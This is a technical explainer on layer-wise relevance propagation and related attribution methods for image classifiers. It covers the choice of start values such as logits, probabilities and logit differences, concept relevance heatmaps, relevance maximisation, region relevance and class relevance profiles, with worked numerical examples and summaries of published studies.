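Rⱼ = Σₖ (pₖ / zₖ) · aⱼwⱼₖ

The factor pₖ / zₖ is about 0.30 for A, 0.28 for B and −0.38 for C. Class C has a probability of only 7.6 percent, but its factor is the largest in magnitude because its logit is close to zero. The factor is negative, so it reverses the sign of each neuron's contribution to C. Neuron 1 lowers C's logit by 1.2 but receives +0.456 in relevance from C, well over a third of the neuron's total. Neuron 3 raises C's logit but receives −0.190, and its total is negative.

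These effects can be arbitrarily large. If C's bias were 0.39, its logit would be −0.01 and neuron 1 would have a relevance of 11.6. With a bias of 0.41, the logit would be 0.01 and the relevance −10.4. The probability of C differs by less than 0.2 percentage points between the two cases.

Expressing relevance as a percentage of a logit has the same effect. Neuron 1 accounts for 600 percent of C's logit and neuron 3 for −250 percent, although neuron 1 works against C and neuron 3 supports it. The unscaled values, −1.2 and 0.5, have the right signs.

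One can also carry the calculation through the softmax by multiplying each activation by the gradient of the probability. For A, this gives 0.462, −0.348 and −0.037. Neuron 3's relevance is negative here because it raises A's logit slightly but raises the other two by more, which lowers A's probability. However, these values shrink as the network becomes confident. *Deep Relevance Regularization* (2019) gives the gradient for two classes as p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a probability of 50 percent and 0.001 at 99.9 percent. Two images with much the same evidence can therefore get relevances of very different sizes, which makes them hard to compare.

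### A change of weights that no prediction reveals

A single logit avoids these distortions, but the relevance computed from it can change even when the classifier's probabilities don't. Suppose we add 0.5 to neuron 2's weight for every class, so that the weights become 0, 1.5 and 0.8. Every logit rises by half of neuron 2's activation, here to 2.2, 2.0 and 0.3. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so no probability changes for any image. But neuron 2's relevance to A goes from −0.5 to 0. Adding 1 instead would make it +0.5, and a neuron that counted against A would appear to support it.

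Its relevance to the difference between A and B does not change. It was −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 before and is 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 now, because the added amount appears in both terms and cancels. Its relevance to the difference between A and the mean logit is also unchanged, for the same reason.

The relevances do change with the other two start values. Neuron 2's relevance, summed over all the logits, rises from 0.8 to 2.3. When propagation starts from the probabilities, the three neurons' relevances change from 1.165, 0.014 and −0.105 to 0.241, 0.515 and 0.191. Neuron 1's weights are unchanged, but it loses most of its relevance because C's logit has become positive and the sign reversal has disappeared.

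Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, used this freedom to manipulate the heatmaps of Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a late layer by their gradients. They took a VGG19 network, summed the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The network's probabilities stayed the same. But when Grad-CAM started from a logit, it highlighted the top left corner for both the soccer ball and the maze classes. When it started from a probability, its maps did not change. Lerma and Lucas therefore recommend probabilities, and say that their argument extends easily to LRP. Their remedy works for gradients, but the three-class example shows that it fails if one only replaces the logits with probabilities in LRP-0, because LRP-0 still divides by the logits.

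Lerma and Lucas also point out that further training would not undo their change, since the loss depends only on the probabilities. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary output layer. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for neuron *j*'s weight to class *k* is aⱼ(pₖ − yₖ), where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both the probabilities and the yₖ add up to 1, so these gradients add up to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of a neuron's weights at its random initial value, unless weight decay shrinks it towards zero. Optimisers such as Adam scale the step for each weight separately, so they can change the sum even though the loss does not depend on it. When relevance propagation starts from all the logits, each neuron's activation is multiplied by this sum.

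Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the image to every logit does not affect the classifier. They conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own", and ask why explanations of single logits still look so sensible in practice. They hypothesize that a trained network's logit partly measures how typical the image is of the class, which softmax then discards. In their experiments, training a network so that its logits described the data better in this sense improved its gradient maps, and training it the other way made them worse.

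So the part that all the logits share may contain information that could help detect unfamiliar images, even though it has no effect on the choice between classes. The risk is that two networks with identical predictions can produce different detectors. For example, a detector that compares lists of relevance to A would use neuron 2 in the original network but ignore it after the change, when its relevance is zero for every image.

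### Choosing a start value

The best start value depends on the question. For explaining why the network preferred A to B, it is the difference between their logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the example the difference is 0.2, so A is about 1.22 times as probable as B. The neurons' relevances to this difference are 1.6, −1.5 and −0.1, which sum to zero, so A's whole lead comes from the biases. Relevance to logit A alone does not show this, because neuron 1 dominates it. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses the same difference to measure the importance of concepts, which are directions in the feature layer that represent a recognisable pattern.

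If there is no clear rival, one can subtract the mean of all the logits. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, found this necessary in the language model GPT-2, whose logits are typically around −100. When they started from the raw logit, the relevances mostly reflected this arbitrary offset and summed to a negative number in 99.5 percent of examples. AttnLRP then scored 6 percent on a faithfulness test where chance is about 50 percent, so its rankings were nearly reversed. Chen and colleagues switched to the mean-centred logit, or to the difference between two logits when the task had a natural rival.

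However, the mean gives all classes equal weight. In the example, C counts as much as B although it is far less likely, and in a network with 1,000 classes, the closest competing classes make up only a tiny part of the average. The gradient of the logarithm of the probability weights competing classes by their probabilities, but it also vanishes when the probability is close to 1.

Experiments on pixels and words confirm that it matters whether one explains the logit, the probability or the log-probability, but their results differ on which is best. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) found that rankings of the words in a prompt had a rank correlation of 0.62 between explanations of the logit and of the probability, and 0.57 between the logit and the log-probability. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), a variant of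 integrated gradients scored worse when applied to the logit than to the probability in all nine settings. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) instead recommends logits for integrated gradients and similar methods and probabilities for class activation maps, though the gap narrows as the number of classes grows. All three papers computed explanations at the input, so their results include effects of the lower layers that don't arise when the explanation stops at the feature layer. For that layer the algebra is a better guide, and it supports using differences of logits to explain a choice between classes.

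Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, instead trained a copy of the output layer to answer a separate yes-or-no question for each class, and used the copy's weights for the explanation. Because the classes no longer compete, shifting all the scores by the same amount changes the outputs, so training determines the sign of each weight. On photographs of 200 bird species, they kept only the regions of each image that a ResNet-50's map highlighted and measured how much confidence the network lost. The new weights reduced the average loss from 44 to 14 percent, but with VGG-16 on photographs of cars, they increased it from 31 to 44 percent. They also belong to a different classifier from the one that made the prediction, so they can only explain it indirectly.

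### Dividing a neuron's relevance over the image

Average pooling is also linear, so a neuron's relevance in ResNet-18 divides exactly among the 49 positions of its map. *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models* (2024) describes this as two steps of LRP. The first step assigns the pooled value a relevance equal to its activation times its weight, and the second distributes that relevance through the pooling layer to the positions. Each of the N positions receives its own activation times the weight, divided by N.

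Suppose the maps in the example have only four positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Relevance to A, all neurons | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0 | |

Neuron 1's relevance of 2 splits into 1.5 at position 1 and 0.5 at position 2. Neuron 2's relevance of −0.5 is all at position 3. Summing the neurons' relevances at each position gives the last row, which totals 1.6. Adding the bias of 0.1 gives the logit.

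The last row is a class activation map, a type of heatmap that *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced without reference to relevance propagation. The paper computed the map as a sum of the channel maps, weighted by the output weights, and showed that the class score is the sum of the map over all positions. Class activation mapping is therefore LRP-0 stopped at the last convolutional layer, apart from the scale and the treatment of the bias. Many versions set negative values to zero for display, which in the example would hide position 3, and the map would no longer add up to the logit.

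Because the division is exact, one can add up the relevance of any region. In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, Setpal and Liu (2026) did this for a ResNet-50 trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds on photographs that showed each kind of bird only in its usual surroundings. The background accounted for 46 percent of the relevance map's absolute values. When the birds appeared in the wrong surroundings, accuracy fell from 98.7 to 41.7 percent.

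The maps have the same weakness as the totals, to a greater degree. Setpal and Liu prove that one can add any map to the maps of every class without changing the prediction. In the example, adding 0.5 to neuron 2's weights changes position 3 of A's map from −0.5 to 0. The differences between classes' maps again stay the same, and Setpal and Liu prove that these differences completely determine the probabilities. The weakness matters when a training procedure penalises relevance in the background, because the network could then satisfy the penalty by changing the maps without changing its decisions. They suggest that this is why two earlier procedures did no better than ordinary training on 1,000-class photographs with replaced backgrounds. Their own procedure, which is based on differences, gained about one percentage point on the same task.

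The same calculation gives a full set of logits for each position. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applied the output layer, bias included, to each position separately and showed that the image's logits are the average of these local ones. In the example, the local logits for A are 6.1, 2.5, −1.9 and 0.1, which average 1.7. At position 3, the local logit for B is 3.9, so this part of the image looks like B even though the network chose A. Karjauv tested this on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong. A ResNet-50 classified 7.2 percent of the images correctly, but in 38.9 percent the right class had the highest logit at one or more positions. Some of these matches may be due to chance, because each image has many positions.

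A position in the feature map does not correspond to exactly one region of the image, because earlier layers have already mixed information from different places. Karjauv found much more mixing in two networks with attention layers than in ResNet-50. The networks with attention layers predicted the object's class somewhere in the background in about 90 percent of images, but in only 36 to 38 percent after Karjauv covered the object. For ResNet-50, the figures were 34.5 and 28.7 percent. A transformer such as DeiT-S computes its logits from the class token alone, so there is no average over positions to divide, and finding where a neuron's relevance comes from requires propagating it through the attention layers.

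### When activations can be negative

The formula aⱼwⱼₖ also holds for a transformer if the activations aⱼ are those entering the output layer, after any final layer normalisation.

After a ReLU, activations are never negative, so a neuron's relevance to a class is either zero or has the same sign as its weight. Neuron 2 can therefore count against A to varying degrees, but never support it. If its activation were −1, its relevance to A would be (−1) × (−0.5) = +0.5. Activations can be negative in a transformer, so the same neuron can support a class in one image and oppose it in another, even when its activation is equally large in both.

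A value of zero also no longer shows that a pattern is absent. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) makes a related argument about the input of a network. One can add a constant to every input and adjust the first layer's biases so that nothing else in the network changes, yet some attributions come out differently. The same is possible at the feature layer of a transformer, since layer normalisation normally ends by adding a learned constant to each entry. If we lower neuron 3's constant by 1 and adjust the output biases to compensate, its activation goes from 0.5 to −0.5 and every logit stays the same, but its relevance to A changes from 0.1 to −0.1.

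Taking the difference between two classes does not help here, because the change affects the activation and not the weights. Neuron 3's relevance to A minus B still changes from −0.1 to +0.1. One remedy is to subtract each neuron's average activation over the training images, as in the earlier example. The average shifts by the same amount as the activation, so the difference stays the same. If a difference of logits is used as well, neither kind of change affects the relevances, but they then explain how the image differs from the average and not the logit difference itself.

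## Showing what a relevant neuron responds to in the image

A relevance score shows how much a channel contributed to a class, but not what the channel detects. Achtibat and colleagues developed two techniques to find out. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) draws a heatmap for a single channel, showing where in the image its evidence came from. Relevance maximisation collects images in which the channel mattered, so a person can look for what they have in common.

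### Heatmaps for single channels

CRP repeats in a hidden layer what LRP does at the output, where it keeps the relevance of only one class:

1. Propagate the relevance from the chosen class back to the layer of interest.
2. Add up each channel's relevance over all its positions and rank the channels.
3. Choose one or more channels and set the relevance of all the others to zero.
4. Continue to the pixels with the usual rules.

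The formula for the messages gains one factor:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · mⱼ · Rⱼ

Here mⱼ is 1 if neuron *j* belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. In layers with no chosen channels, mⱼ is 1 for every neuron. If two layers have chosen channels, the map contains only the relevance that passed through a chosen channel in both.

The fractions zᵢⱼ / zⱼ come from the forward pass and do not depend on the choice, so the maps of different channels add up. Take again the neurons *j* and *k* with relevances 4 and −2, and suppose that P, Q and S are pixels:

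| Neurons kept | P | Q | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *j* only | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| *k* only | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| Both | 2.5 | 1.5 | −2 | 2 |

The last row is the ordinary LRP map. Each row adds up to the relevance of the neurons kept, apart from any relevance assigned to biases in lower layers, so one can measure a channel's contribution by summing its map.

The channel maps add up to the full map only if all the relevance passes through the chosen layer. In a ResNet, the skip connections carry some of it past the layers inside a block, so the maps for those layers leave that part out. All the relevance does pass through the outputs of whole blocks and through the feature layer.

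A channel's total relevance matters because brightness in a heatmap can mislead. For a picture of a dog, Achtibat and colleagues found that a channel for fur contributed more than one for eyes. The eyes looked more important in the ordinary heatmap because the eye channel's relevance was concentrated on a few pixels, while the fur channel's was spread thinly over the animal.

### Choosing example images

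Activation maximisation is the usual way to find out what a channel detects. In its simplest form, it sorts a collection of images by how strongly each one activates the channel and shows the top few. Relevance maximisation instead sorts them by the channel's relevance, either summed over all positions or taken at the position where it is highest. The relevance can be for the image's true class, the predicted class or any other class.

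The two orders differ because a strong activation may have no effect in later layers. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds channel A's activation and subtracts channel B's. An image with activations of 5 and 6 gives −1, so the neuron stays off and passes no relevance to either channel. An image with activations of 3 and 1 gives 2, which turns the neuron on. Activation maximisation would rank the first image higher for both channels, although the network doesn't use either channel's activation in that image. Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between the mean activation and mean relevance of the neurons in one channel of a ResNet.

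For example, the images that most activate channel 350 in a late layer of VGG-16 contain brightly coloured cars and coarsely patterned fruit and vegetables. Of the ten classes with the highest average activation, eight are kinds of vehicle and the others are bananas and artichokes. The top three classes by relevance are alligator, limousine and crocodile. The network apparently uses the channel's response to coarse patterns mostly to recognise reptile scales. In the alligator picture where the channel is most relevant, it ranks second in its layer, with 5.1 percent of the total absolute relevance. In the ambulance picture that activates it most, it ranks 27th, with 0.8 percent.

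The difference can appear even in the first layer. In a network trained on birds, two channels both respond most strongly to green, but one also responds to yellow. The images in which that channel is most relevant show that the network uses it to detect yellow.

At the feature layer, however, the two methods can rank the images identically. A neuron's relevance to a fixed class is its activation times a fixed weight, so the rankings match if the weight is positive. They can differ if each image is scored for its own class, because the weight then changes from image to image.

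Relevance maximisation also depends less than activation maximisation on whether one sums over positions or takes the highest value. Channel 323 in VGG-16 mostly serves to recognise underwater and other maritime scenes. Ranking images by relevance finds such scenes either way, and so does ranking by summed activation, but ranking by the highest single activation mostly finds the furry legs of dogs. A water texture covers a large part of an image, which the highest single value does not take into account.

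Whole images often contain distracting objects, so Achtibat and colleagues crop each example to the region that the most active or relevant neuron can receive input from. They compute a heatmap for the channel and black out the parts of the image where it falls below 40 percent of its highest value. In one case, the heatmap showed that the channel was responding to the stripes on a bird's breast, not the striking red spot on its head.

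One can also collect examples separately for each class. The examples for channel 457 show a mixture of objects, but sorting them by class gives strawberries, the red stripes of ambulances, and the red combs and wattles of hens. This makes it fairly clear that the channel responds to red.

Choosing images by relevance leaves out those that activate a channel without affecting the class. Such images still help describe what the channel detects and could matter for unfamiliar inputs. Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both sets.

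### A woodpecker and a bee-eater

Achtibat and colleagues applied both techniques to a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a spotted woodpecker. A ResNet-34 trained on 200 bird species had classified the photograph correctly. The ordinary heatmap highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. The heatmap alone does not show whether colour or shape mattered, or how much the plumage contributed.

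Of the five most relevant channels in an intermediate layer, two respond to dots, and their relevance maps covered the bird's body. A channel for red spots and another for black eyes were relevant on the head, and a fifth, for elongated dots and stripes, was relevant on the wings. Summing the maps showed that the dotted texture was the most important feature, although the ordinary heatmap had highlighted the head.

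To see all the channels together, they divided the photograph into small regions of similar pixels and coloured each region by the channel with the highest total relevance there. In the tail, the channel for red spots had the second-highest total, because the network had also used a red stripe in the tail feathers.

The names "dots" and "red spot" are the researchers' interpretations of the example images. At first the examples came only from the bird photographs. Pictures of one species share many features, so it is hard to tell which one a channel responds to. Adding photographs of other subjects made that feature easier to identify.

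The same approach can reveal when a correct answer has a questionable basis. VGG-16 recognised swimming trunks in a picture of a man standing in water, but the five most relevant channels in the layer responded to the upper body, skin, hair and water, and none seemed to respond to the trunks.

CRP can also break a channel down into channels of the layer below. It keeps only the chosen channel's relevance, propagates it down one layer and sums the relevance each lower channel receives over all positions. The lower channels with the largest sums contributed most. Breaking these down further requires a separate backward pass for each, because a single pass would mix their contributions.

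Achtibat and colleagues drew the result as a graph for a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, classified by VGG-16. They started from channel 102, whose examples show animals on branches. In the two layers below, the channels that contributed most were those for horizontal wood and brown, knobby shapes, which correspond to the branch, and those for colourful feathers and threads, which correspond to the plumage. The graph applies only to this image, since other combinations of lower channels can activate the same channel in other images. In a similar graph for a leopard, a channel whose examples show animals in dry grassland depended mostly on lower channels for vegetation and only partly on those for spots.

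### The user study

Achtibat and colleagues tested these explanations in the user study described earlier, in which people judged whether a black border had affected a prediction. Both networks were fine-tuned versions of VGG-16, and every image had the border.

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and did not need any knowledge of AI. Each saw explanations from only one method, with 25 people per method. One group saw CRP maps together with examples chosen by relevance. The other four saw ordinary heatmaps from LRP, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients or SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the best method, the runner-up and the worst:

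| Method | Border affected the prediction (true positive rate) | Border had no effect (true negative rate) |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1 | 72.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7 | 49.7 |

Guessing would give 50 percent in both columns. Grad-CAM helped people notice the border's influence, but when the border had no effect, they still blamed it almost half the time. Overall accuracy was significantly higher with CRP than with each of the other methods.

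Participants' impressions poorly reflected how well they did. Those who saw integrated gradients did worst but were the most confident, at about 77 percent, followed by those who saw CRP, at about 76 percent. Participants rated the fine-grained maps from integrated gradients and LRP as the clearest. CRP may have been rated low for clarity because it gave participants more information to take in.

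The study covers only one shortcut, and participants knew in advance what to look for. The results do not show how much CRP would help people notice a shortcut that nobody suspects, which is harder. No group saw examples chosen by activation, so the study also cannot show whether choosing them by relevance made a difference.

### Relevance of several channels together

Following the most relevant channel down through the layers can miss the most important combination of channels. Suppose channel A has a relevance of 5, with 1 unit coming from each of five lower channels, while channel B has a relevance of 4, with 3 units coming from a single lower channel. Starting with A leads to a pair that carries 1 unit, less than the 3 units carried by B and its main contributor.

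Xiong and colleagues address this with their path-based definition of relevance, the normalised relevance measure. A path contains one neuron from each layer, and the joint relevance of two channels in different layers is the total relevance of all paths that pass through both. A pixel's value in a CRP map is likewise the joint relevance of the pixel, the channel and the class.

They also define an additive relevance, which divides each path's relevance equally among its neurons and adds up the shares of those in the set. The following invented example shows the difference. The network has two lower and two upper channels, each with a single neuron, and every path has four neurons, including the input and the output:

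| | Upper channel 1 | Upper channel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower channel 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Lower channel 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The joint relevance with upper channel 1 is 0.4 for lower channel 1 but only 0.1 for lower channel 2. The additive relevance is 0.25 for both pairs. Additive relevance always equals the sum of the individual relevances divided by the number of neurons in a path, so it cannot show whether two channels work together. Its advantage over joint relevance is that it divides the output among all the neurons in the network without counting anything twice. If all paths have positive relevance, adding a channel from another layer can only reduce joint relevance.

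To test joint relevance, Xiong and colleagues removed channels and measured the effect on the output. For channels A and B, they calculated

output − output without A − output without B + output without both

Suppose the output is 10 and falls to 7 without A, 8 without B and 7 without both. The result is 10 − 7 − 8 + 7 = 2. Removing B makes no difference once A is gone, so all of B's contribution of 2 depended on A.

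On 100 photographs, the joint relevance of channel pairs in VGG-16 had a correlation of 0.53 with this measure, while the sum of the two individual relevances had a correlation of almost zero. Additive relevance would do equally badly because it is proportional to that sum. Joint relevance had a much smaller advantage for groups of neurons formed by clustering the activations at different positions, with a correlation of 0.40 compared with 0.33 for the sum. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation for joint relevance was 0.95 for pairs of neurons but only 0.45 when the set also included an input pixel.

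The most relevant pairs often depended on a specific part of the object. In three photographs, their maps highlighted a bird's head, whales' fins and the body of a fish.

### Which channels a region of the image uses

CRP starts from a channel and finds the pixels. Gibaru and Nyiri also ask the reverse question, such as which channels carry the evidence from a dog's head. They illustrate both directions with a small network whose output is 6:

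| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through hidden neuron 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Through hidden neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Direct connection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Ordinary LRP gives only the bottom row of the table. CRP gives the row for one hidden neuron, and region relevance gives a column. A neuron's region relevance is its relevance times the share of that relevance that ends up in the region. Hidden neuron 1 has a relevance of 3, two thirds of which goes to input 2, so its region relevance for that input is 2. One backward pass gives the relevances, and one forward pass per region gives the shares for every neuron. Filling in the same table with CRP would take a backward pass for each channel.

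Gibaru and Nyiri applied this to VGG-16 and 200 photographs of cats and dogs, using the z⁺ rule. They used existing annotations to divide each picture into head, body and background. In the median photograph, the head covered 21 percent of the image but accounted for 42 percent of the logit. The body accounted for 22 percent of the logit and the background for 18 percent, and most of the rest went to biases. The head received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body.

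Half of the evidence from the head passed through 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer, and through 65 of 512 one block earlier. The ten channels that carried the most evidence from the head received 76 percent of their evidence from the head, and typically only three of them were also among the top ten for the body. The network therefore seems to process the two parts largely through different channels, although some combine evidence from both.

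The exact figures depend on the propagation rule. With another rule, which sends more of an active neuron's relevance to its positive contributions, half of the head's evidence came from 31 channels, and only two of the top ten channels were the same under both rules. Gibaru and Nyiri also caution that these shares are not a causal test, so removing the 24 channels would not necessarily remove half of the head's effect.

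On 50 other photographs, the z⁺ maps for the two highest-scoring classes ranked the pixels almost identically, with a correlation of 1.00 to two decimal places. Both rules in the region experiment had this property, so the results may show how the network recognises a cat or dog in general more than how it tells one breed from another.

Adding up relevance by object is also useful outside image classification. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) studied programs that learn to play video games. They kept the neurons that accounted for 90 percent of the relevance in the last hidden layer, mapped each one back to the screen and added up the relevance on objects such as the ball and paddle. Repeating this during training showed how the program's reliance on each object changed.

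### Channels without a single meaning

All these methods can treat a channel as a unit, but a channel may not correspond to a single concept. Channel 350 responds to both cars and coarse patterns, and a set of eight examples might show only one of the two. Collecting examples for each class separately makes this less likely, but the user still has to choose the right classes.

Conversely, several channels can share a concept. When VGG-16 classified a photograph of a hedge maze, four of the five most relevant channels responded to stripes or parallel lines and located them on the paths. Ranking channels individually can therefore understate a concept's importance. But channels that seem to share a concept are not necessarily interchangeable, as the four channels for buttons and keys showed.

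Some explanations remain unclear even with good maps. In an image of a koala, Achtibat and colleagues found four relevant channels that mapped to the animal's face but could not work out what they detected. CRP gives each channel's exact share of the relevance, but this does not show what the channel detects.

### Evidence from something absent

A neuron can also respond to the absence of something. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation. This requires only a negative weight from a neuron in a lower layer that detects the concept and a positive input from something else. For example, a neuron might respond to a dog's coat unless it also receives a signal for the wrong kind of snout.

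A heatmap cannot show this directly, because the missing snout has no pixels to highlight. The lower neuron that would detect it has zero activation, so it contributes nothing and receives no relevance. All the relevance goes to the coat, even though the prediction also depended on the snout's absence. Using the average activation as the baseline at the feature layer would give this neuron some relevance, but that relevance would still have no location in the image.

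Hesse and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network that classified images by whether they contained a green pixel. The "no green pixel" output had positive weights from red and blue pixels and a negative weight from green ones. For images without green, the attribution map highlighted only red and blue pixels, which don't help distinguish the classes.

They propose two remedies. The first is to compute the map for a class on images of other classes, where the missing concept may be present and receive negative relevance. In the small network, this correctly highlighted the green pixel. With LRP, this remedy also requires a rule that keeps negative contributions, which rules out z⁺. The second is to search for images that minimize a neuron's activation, measured before the ReLU cuts off negative values.

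To test whether this happens in ordinary classifiers, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each channel or neuron in the last layer before the classifier. They then pasted a small patch into a random corner of each image. In VGG-19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one, but it fell to 0.94 with patches chosen because they activated the channel least. In ResNet-50, the averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The much larger drop with the chosen patches shows that a patch's content can suppress the channel, beyond the effect of pasting something into the image.

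The suppressing patches often came from similar classes. One channel important for recognising Border Collies responded to features of that breed, and patches showing Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppressed it. This pattern could help the classifier tell similar classes apart, but Hesse and colleagues established it only by inspecting examples.

A network can also use the absence of a feature as a shortcut. They trained a network on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. During training, they penalised attribution to the patch for the class "benign". The network still classified only 17 percent of malignant lesions with patches correctly, because it had learned to treat the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalising attribution to the patch for the class "malignant" as well raised accuracy on these lesions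 to 43 percent. On images without patches, the network's average accuracy was then 81 percent, the same as that of a network trained without the shortcut. However, its many errors on malignant lesions with patches suggest that it still used the patch to some extent.

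## What relevance shows about a neuron's role for each class

A relevance score applies to one image. To find a unit's role for a class, one can average its relevance over many images of that class. The list of these averages, one per class, is the unit's class relevance profile.

### Computing a class relevance profile

The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect images of each class that the network classifies correctly, preferably from outside the training data. Misclassified images belong in a separate average, because the unit may have helped to cause the error.
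2. Propagate relevance from the same kind of start value for every image. The logit of the image's own class minus the mean logit works well, since adding a constant to all of a unit's output weights does not affect it.
3. Divide each image's relevances by the sum of their absolute values across the layer. Otherwise, images with large logits would dominate the average.
4. Average each unit's relevance over the images of each class, and record how much it varies between them.

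At the feature layer, the weights are the same for every image, so before normalisation a unit's average relevance for a class is its average activation on images of that class, multiplied by the difference between its weight to the class and its mean weight to all classes. The table gives invented numbers for three units. Each cell lists the values for pylorus, Z-line and cecum, in that order.

| Unit | Average activation | Weight minus mean weight | Average relevance |
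|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 3.0, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.0, −0.5, −0.5 | 3.0, −0.1, −0.1 |
| Shared | 2.0, 2.0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1.0 | 1.0, 1.0, −0.1 |
| Opposing | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.4, 0.4, −0.8 | 0.6, 0.6, −1.2 |

The specialised unit supports only the pylorus. The shared unit helps the network distinguish the pylorus and the Z-line from the cecum, but not from each other. The opposing unit is equally active for all three classes, so its average activations don't show its role. In pictures of the cecum, however, it counts against the cecum.

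The spread matters because different behaviour can produce the same average. The specialised unit's 3.0 could come from a relevance of 3 on every image, or from 6 on half the images and 0 on the rest. In the second case, the unit probably responds to something that only some pictures of the pylorus contain. In a transformer, a unit with a relevance of +2 on half the images and −2 on the other half would average zero and look unused. The same can happen in the lower layers of a ResNet, where a unit's effect on a class depends on the other activations.

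Chhetri and colleagues also average relevance within each class to get the class centroids in NERO. However, they sum each unit's relevance over all the output neurons, which hides which class the unit supports.

### Similar activations, opposite roles

Achtibat and colleagues found the four VGG-16 channels for buttons and keys by comparing activation maps. For each channel, they took the images that best represent it and measured how closely the maps of all the other channels matched its own. By this measure, filters 7, 94, 357 and 446 are similar, but their relevance on example images differs:

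| Filter | What it represents | Relevance for "laptop" | Relevance for "remote control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Round buttons | Negative | Positive |
| 94 | Round buttons and dials | Negative | Positive |
| 357 | Keyboard layout | Positive | Negative |
| 446 | Round and angular buttons | Almost none | Almost none |

These signs come from individual pictures. Only a class profile would show whether they hold for laptops and remote controls in general, and it would have to cover enough classes. Filter 446, for example, looks useless here because the table omits "typewriter keyboard", the class it matters for.

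Even a complete profile doesn't show why a unit is relevant to each class. In another VGG-16 layer, filter 361 responds to thin white strokes. Achtibat and colleagues found it highly relevant for safes, whistles and mops because many photographs of these objects have white-lettered watermarks. It is also highly relevant for pumas, because of their whiskers, and for spider webs. The profile entries for all these classes would be positive, so example images and conditional maps for each class are needed to tell the watermarks from the whiskers.

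### Selective, used or necessary

Chhetri and colleagues motivate NERO with the observation that networks often give individual neurons specialised roles for particular classes. This could mean any of three things:

- The unit is selective: its activation differs between classes.
- The unit is used: its activation affects the class scores.
- The unit is necessary: the network performs worse without it.

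None of these implies the others. A unit with the same activations as the specialised one but equal weights to all classes would be highly selective but have no effect on the prediction. The network uses the opposing unit even though it is not selective. If two units always have the same activation and the same weights, the network uses both but may do just as well with only one. A class relevance profile is evidence that the network uses a unit.

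*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), one of the two works that Chhetri and colleagues cite for their observation, concerns selectivity for concepts rather than classes. Bau and colleagues assembled images with pixel labels for about 1,200 concepts, such as objects, parts, textures and colours. For each channel, they highlighted the positions with the top 0.5 percent of its activations and compared them with the labelled regions. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area that the two cover, and a channel counts as a detector if it scores above 0.04 for at least one concept. This is a low bar, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8 percent of their area.

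The labels were still fairly good. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters found that the automatic label described most of the highlighted patches for 71 percent of the interpretable channels, compared with 91 percent for labels written by people.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual channels are more meaningful than random mixtures of them. They used a rotation to replace AlexNet's 256 channels with 256 random mixtures. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network can still make the same predictions, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. This is good evidence for treating a channel as a unit, but it does not show that a channel serves only one class, since a concept such as a lamp occurs in many kinds of scene.

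### Removing units from trained networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured selectivity for classes directly. Their index compares a unit's average activation on the class that activates it most with its average over all the other classes:

selectivity = (highest − others) / (highest + others)

The score is 0 if the unit is equally active for every class and 1 if it responds to only one. In the earlier table, the specialised unit scores 0.88, the shared unit 0.31 and the opposing unit 0.

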